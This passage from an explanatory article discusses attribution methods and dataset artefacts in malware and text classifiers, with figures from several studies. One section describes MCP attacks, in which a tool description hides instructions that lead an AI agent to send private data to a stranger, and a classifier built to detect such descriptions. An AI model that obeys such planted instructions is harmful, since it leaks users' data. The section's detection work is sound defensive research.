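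The methods were generally less effective on an instruction-tuned Gemma that had not been fine-tuned on these datasets. With the same model filling the gaps, erasure needed 40.8% on the short reviews, compared with 44.8% for a random order. On news, erasure needed 45.0% and the random order 44.9%. Such rankings will probably be less useful to an analyst who prompts a general language model to classify malware than to one who explains a trained classifier.

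Removing words also affected the two versions of Gemma differently. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called a text unusual if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. When they deleted the words that erasure ranked highest, 2.3% of the resulting texts were unusual for the specially trained model and 32.8% for the general one. Replacing the words with the unknown token instead gave 1.8% and 97.3%. They removed 10% to 50% of each text, so a single removal would have a smaller effect.

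Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the test also has a weakness, because the model that fills the gaps may learn to exploit quirks of the classifier. The classifier's output may then change for reasons unrelated to the original words.

### Hidden messages in long prompts

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a short message in a long, irrelevant text and asked a language model about the message. It gave the password to an invented place as "Yin". Only the message, the question and the opening instructions should affect the answer, so they measured the share of total attribution that went to those parts.

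The comparison did not include plain leave-one-out. The closest method it tested was AtMan, which alters the attention to a token and measures the change in the model's confidence. On Llama 2 with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, AtMan assigned 19.9% of its total score to the relevant parts, compared with 11.5% for the gradient norm and 12.2% for gradient times input. With 4,000 tokens, the figures were 4.3%, 2.3% and 1.7%, respectively. Scoring every token equally would have given the relevant parts 7.5% in the shorter prompt and 1.9% in the longer one.

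Zhang and colleagues conclude that the existing methods break down in long prompts, but part of the decline comes from the measure. About 75 tokens were relevant at both lengths, while the number of irrelevant ones grew from 925 to 3,925. Even if each relevant token scored ten times as much as an irrelevant one, the relevant tokens' share of the total score would fall from 45% to 16%.

Comparing the average score per token removes this effect. AtMan's average for relevant tokens was about 3.1 times its average for irrelevant ones at 1,000 tokens, and still 2.4 times at 4,000. For the gradient norm, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.2. AtMan therefore separated relevant from irrelevant words better at both lengths, but neither method separated them cleanly. Summing scores could cause the same problem for leave-one-out on a long malware report, where thousands of tiny drops may add up to more than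 a few large ones. This matters less for a ranked list, as long as the important words are still at the top.

Zhang and colleagues also discarded the lowest-ranked tokens from long question-answering prompts. When they kept only 5% of the tokens, the model Qwen3-14B answered 34.1% of the questions correctly with AtMan's ranking and 10.1% with the gradient norm's. Their own method, which learns how much extra attention each token needs to make the answer more likely, reached 51.2%.

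### Removing words at random

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a softer removal test. It zeroes each word's embedding at random, with a probability that depends on the word's attribution, rather than removing the top-ranked words outright. One version tends to keep words with high attributions and checks whether the output stays the same. The other tends to remove them and checks how much the output changes.

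They found that the original test gives better scores to high attributions even when they are meaningless. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 on the first version of the test. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. Value Zeroing, which zeroes token representations and measures the effect, kept 8 words and scored 0.032. The random attributions scored better than every established method in the comparison simply because they left more of the text in place.

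To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each attribution $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to a power $\alpha$. They choose $\alpha$ so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi ,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. Taking their square roots gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. The order stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

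The corrected test used a Llama model and a Mistral model with five datasets. When the test kept the important words, Value Zeroing and gradient times input scored almost the same, averaging 0.495 and 0.504 on one model and 0.463 and 0.467 on the other. Random attributions averaged 0.427 and 0.365 on the same two models.

When the test removed the important words, Value Zeroing did better than gradient times input on one model, scoring 0.516 against 0.493. On the other model, the ranking depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where the scores were several times higher than on some of the others. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.568 for Value Zeroing, 0.549 for gradient times input and 0.502 for random attributions. With BoolQ included, they are 0.766, 0.878 and 0.779.

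## When the top words reflect the dataset and not the malware

A word's average drop can correctly measure how much a classifier relies on that word even when the word has nothing to do with malware. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise the computer on which a report was recorded, removing that computer's name lowers the score, so the name correctly ranks high on the list. Such a word is a dataset artefact, a pattern that separates the classes because of how the data were collected rather than what malware does.

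The studies of artefacts described here ranked inputs with Shapley values, gradients, network weights or a decision tree that imitates the classifier, and none used leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would probably have revealed many of the same artefacts, since it also measures what the classifier uses.

### Malware on one machine, ordinary software on another

*Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI* (Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues) describes several artefacts in its own data. The team logged what Windows programs did as they ran, using a virtual machine for malware and physical computers for benign programs. The file paths in the malware logs consistently contained "HarddiskVolume2", and those in the benign logs contained "HarddiskVolume3". The number depends on the machine's disks, but a text classifier could have used this one token to separate the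 classes perfectly.

Gwak and colleagues noticed the difference and left file names out. Their random forest received only counts of each event type, and it still classified every test program correctly. To find out why, they used TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate Shapley values for decision trees, which showed that the benign programs had a count of zero for every file and registry event. That was implausible for programs such as Word and Chrome, which use files constantly. The logging tool had produced events faster than the computer could save them, so new events had overwritten old ones.

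After the benign programs were recorded again, accuracy was 99.6%. Differences in the recording setup may still have raised that figure, because the malware logs came from a virtual machine with a simulated network and the benign logs did not.

Gwak and colleagues' second dataset had 148 malicious and 148 benign scripts for PowerShell, a Windows command language. Accuracy was again 100% at first. One of the most important features counted how often a script read a file's extended attributes, which happened 78.9 times on average in benign logs and 1.5 times in malicious ones. When they ran both kinds of script on the same varied set of machines, the averages were 4.4 for benign logs and 6.4 for malicious ones, and accuracy fell to 85%.

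The explanations also exposed doubtful labels. One script labelled malicious only printed a sentence on the screen. Gwak and colleagues removed it, which seems right, but correcting only the labels that differ from the model's predictions tends to raise its measured accuracy. A developer should also review a random sample of the labels that match the predictions.

### Tool descriptions that give orders

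The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools. An agent reads a description of each tool before choosing one, and a malicious description can contain hidden instructions, for example to send private data to a stranger. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of classifier to recognise such descriptions. All three correctly classified all 142 test items (94 benign and 48 malicious).

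For one of the classifiers, a BERT model, Mattsson and colleagues scored tokens with gradient times input, summed over each token's embedding. "Must", "should" and "will" ranked high as signs of malice, while "about", "get" and "details" were signs of benign tools. "Delete" and "execute" were not among the most influential malicious tokens. They conclude that the model learned that malicious descriptions often contain step-by-step or prescriptive instructions. This is reasonable because the attack works by giving the agent orders.

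The model may also have learned to recognise a writing style. All the malicious descriptions came from the benchmark introduced in *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Language models wrote them from three templates, each with a worked example, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Two of the examples contain "must" and the third contains "will". The benign descriptions came from public code repositories, where developers had written them for ordinary use. A classifier could separate the two sets by style without learning anything about attacks.

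"Must" would rank high under either explanation, so its high rank doesn't show which one is correct. The low rank of "delete" doesn't show this either, since many harmless tools delete files.

The perfect score doesn't show how well the model would detect attacks written by other people, because the test items came from the same two collections as the training data. Even for malicious descriptions from this benchmark, 48 correct answers out of 48 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that the single source limits what their model has learned, and that the task may be fairly trivial for models like these.

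A developer could test the style explanation by asking the same language models to write harmless descriptions with legitimate instructions, such as "you must enter a date". If these descriptions get high scores and removing "must" lowers them, the classifier is reacting to the word even where there is no attack.

### A string that marks unpacked programs

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, deliberately built an artefact into their training data. They studied packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until it runs. Malware authors use it to hide code, but ordinary developers also use it to protect or shrink their software. In the first experiment, all 4,396 benign programs were unpacked and all 4,396 malicious ones were packed.

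TRUSTEE, a tool for explaining models, trained a small decision tree to imitate the neural network classifier and ranked the features the tree used. In four of five runs, the top feature was the string "QQSV", which is machine code displayed as text. Each letter corresponds to one instruction that saves a value in memory, and compilers often produce this sequence in ordinary programs.

The string "QQSV" occurred in 3,018 of the benign files (69%) and in about 340 to 370 of the malicious ones (8%), because packing scrambles the code. A rule that called files with the string benign and all others malicious would be right about 80% of the time on this dataset, mostly by detecting packing.

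"QQSV" points to benign software, so its average drop would probably be negative, and it would appear at the bottom of a list sorted from highest drop to lowest. An analyst looking for artefacts should therefore read both ends of the list.

When Mohammed and Zhang added packed benign programs, the top features changed to byte sequences from digital signatures, which identify a program's publisher. In the third experiment, one such sequence occurred in 61% of the unpacked benign programs, 67% of the packed benign ones and 4% of the malware. Mohammed and Zhang count these sequences as artefacts too. That seems a little strict, because a signature can be evidence of where a program came from, even though it isn't behaviour. It would be misleading mainly if the benign collection contained far more signed software than people normally use.

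Their results on a second dataset, EMBER, are harder to interpret. In two of three runs, a single feature had all of the importance, but the feature differed between those two runs. They conclude that the classifier depends on one feature at a time. But the importance was measured on TRUSTEE's small tree, and a tree with only one feature may be a poor copy of a classifier made of 500 trees.

Artefacts also appear in classifiers that read a file's raw bytes. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) applied integrated gradients to two such classifiers on 420 files and measured each region's share of the squared attributions. Code received about half, but the unused filler between sections received 26% and 41% in benign files, compared with 9% and 11% in malware. Part of this may come from using an empty file as the baseline,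 because even a filler byte then counts as content.

Classifiers don't always rely mainly on packing. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) trained random forests on benign programs and 67,000 malware samples, 100 from each of 670 families. The share of packed samples in a family had almost no correlation (0.015) with how easily the family was detected. If the classifiers had relied mainly on packing, they should have done better on the heavily packed families. They may still have used it, because the important features included the randomness of file sections, which packing increases.

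### A strange number that was real evidence

Odd-looking tokens can carry information about the malware, so the "QQSV" example doesn't justify deleting them all. The ranking by Rosenberg and colleagues included hexadecimal values that gave the size of a section of encrypted malicious code. They remark that a security researcher might have discarded such values.

The number is real evidence because it comes from the malware, not from the sandbox. But the evidence is narrow, since a new version with a longer piece of code would have a different size.

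The network's high accuracy at telling Russian from Chinese malware doesn't show how useful the number is. Rosenberg and colleagues tested on 1,000 files from two families that were absent from the training data, so a size that identifies a training family probably contributed little. This was a much harder test than a random split, and they chose two families that both give remote control of a computer, so that the network could not tell them apart by function alone. With only two families, though, a classifier that assigned each whole family to a country at random would get both right a quarter of the time.

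The hexadecimal numbers in Nebula's list for benign software could be evidence of this kind or leftovers from the sandbox. An analyst can't tell which from their appearance alone and needs another way to check.

### Reading the token in context

The first step is to open a random selection of reports that contain the token and read the text around it, including the label of the field it came from. The label can show whether a number describes the file, as it does after "section size", or the machine, as it does after "disk volume". For "QQSV", Mohammed and Zhang found from the surrounding bytes that the string was in the part of the file that holds code.

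A high-ranking token that names the sandbox, its user account or its disk is almost certainly an artefact. A token that names an action, such as adding a program to the list that starts at login, may be evidence of malice, but the "must" example shows that a plausible explanation isn't enough. Sometimes reading the context doesn't help. Dambra and colleagues found the strings ":0806" and "L$ H" among their top features and could not tell what they meant. Another, "QQQQS3", helped separate malware families and looks like more machine code displayed as text.

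### Counting by class and by source

The next step is to count how many malicious and benign documents contain the token, separately for each source of data. Here is an invented example with two sources:

| Source | Malicious documents with the token | Benign documents with the token |
|---|---|---|
| X | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Y | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| **Both** | **820 of 1,000 (82%)** | **180 of 1,000 (18%)** |

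If a token appears mainly in documents from source X, and most of those documents are malicious, the token looks like strong evidence of malware in the combined data. This can happen even when the token is equally common in malicious and benign documents within each source. If it were also more common in malware within each source, that would be better evidence that it is related to malware.

This comparison needs sources that contain both classes. In the data of Mattsson and colleagues, every malicious description came from one source and every benign one from another, so half of the table would be empty. Counting can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the attack in that data, even if the developer adds more documents from the same two sources.

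A difference in the counts also doesn't prove that the classifier uses the token. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give an example in *UNMASK* from a dataset of sentence pairs. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a model trained on the data may or may not have learned this pattern. They therefore look for such patterns in one part of the data, confirm them in another, and have a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. If the predicted probability falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

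On the sentence pairs, BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa used six. On sentiment data, the study found no patterns that the classifier used. In malware detection, the average drop can replace the rewriting step. A token with a large drop that differs between sources but not between classes within a source is probably an artefact that the classifier relies on.

Ravuru and Srivastava also use a quicker check, which looks only at documents where the pattern points to the wrong answer. For a malware classifier, these are the benign reports that contain a supposedly malicious token. If these reports cause false alarms more often than other benign reports from the same source, the classifier may be giving the token too much weight. The cause could also be something else that tends to occur with the token, so removing the token from those reports and seeing whether the alarms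 stop is a useful test.

### Testing on a source or family the classifier hasn't seen

A random split puts documents from every source in both the training and test data, so a classifier that recognises sources still gets a high score. The alternative is to train on all the sources but one and test on that one.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared random splits with leaving out whole datasets, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts for language models. The classifiers read the internal activity of a Llama model. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The chance of ranking such a pair in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

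Many of the datasets contained only one class, so anything that identified the dataset also identified the class. But accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both classes. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

Fomin also measured how much each feature depended on a particular dataset. If $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the retention is

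$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j} .$$

If a feature's weight changes from 2.0 to 1.9, 2.1 and 0.1 when three datasets are left out in turn, its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05. Nearly all its weight comes from the third dataset. In one of Fomin's classifiers, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had a retention below 0.5. Six of these 14 were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones, so a simple count by class would have made them look like good evidence.

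For a neural network, an analyst could replace the weights with average drops in the logit, calculated on the same documents each time. Low retention can also have an innocent cause, because retraining may shift weight between redundant words. It helps to look at the results on the source left out as well:

| Result on the new source | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high, and removing the token still lowers the scores of malicious documents | The token is useful beyond one collection, unless both sources share the same artefact |
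| Accuracy stays high, but the token is rare | The classifier has other evidence, and the token may be specific to a family or source |
| Accuracy falls, and benign documents with the token get high scores that drop without it | The token causes false alarms and is probably an artefact |
| Accuracy falls, but removing the token changes little | Other tokens are the main problem |

Leaving out a malware family tests whether a classifier works on new families, which is different from testing whether it relies on artefacts of the dataset. File names and section sizes specific to one family don't help identify a new one, but they are still valid evidence of the family they came from. When Dambra and colleagues tested their classifiers on families missing from the training data, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 81.5% for features of the file itself, but only from 92.9% to 89.8% for behaviour recorded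 in a sandbox. Behaviour seems to carry over better to new families, which is encouraging for classifiers that use sandbox reports. But if all the malware ran in the same sandbox, a family test can still miss an artefact of that sandbox.

### Retraining on balanced data

If a token still looks suspicious, the developer can change the training data so that the suspected cause is equally common in both classes, and retrain the classifier. For "HarddiskVolume2", that means running malware and benign programs on the same machines. For "must", it means adding harmless descriptions that give instructions and malicious ones written by other authors.

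Equal numbers of malicious and benign documents aren't enough to keep the top words from reflecting the dataset. The dataset that produced "QQSV" had 4,396 of each. Fomin tried balancing the classes and six other standard remedies, and none closed the gap between performance on random splits and on unseen datasets.

If accuracy falls after the change, as it did from 100% to 85% for the PowerShell scripts, the earlier figure probably depended on the artefact. The developer should measure both classifiers on the same balanced test set, since otherwise the new test may just be harder. If accuracy holds and the token loses its high rank, the classifier could use other features, which may be real evidence or another artefact, as when digital signatures replaced "QQSV" as the feature it relied on. The developer needs to rank the tokens again and check the new top tokens in the same way. A token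 whose removal still causes a large drop after balancing is a better candidate for real evidence, but balancing only addresses the causes that the developer thought to balance.

Deleting the suspicious token from the vocabulary is quicker but may achieve very little. When Fomin removed the 14 features that depended on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features made up for them. Similarly, a malware classifier without "HarddiskVolume2" in its vocabulary may still identify the virtual machine by its user name.
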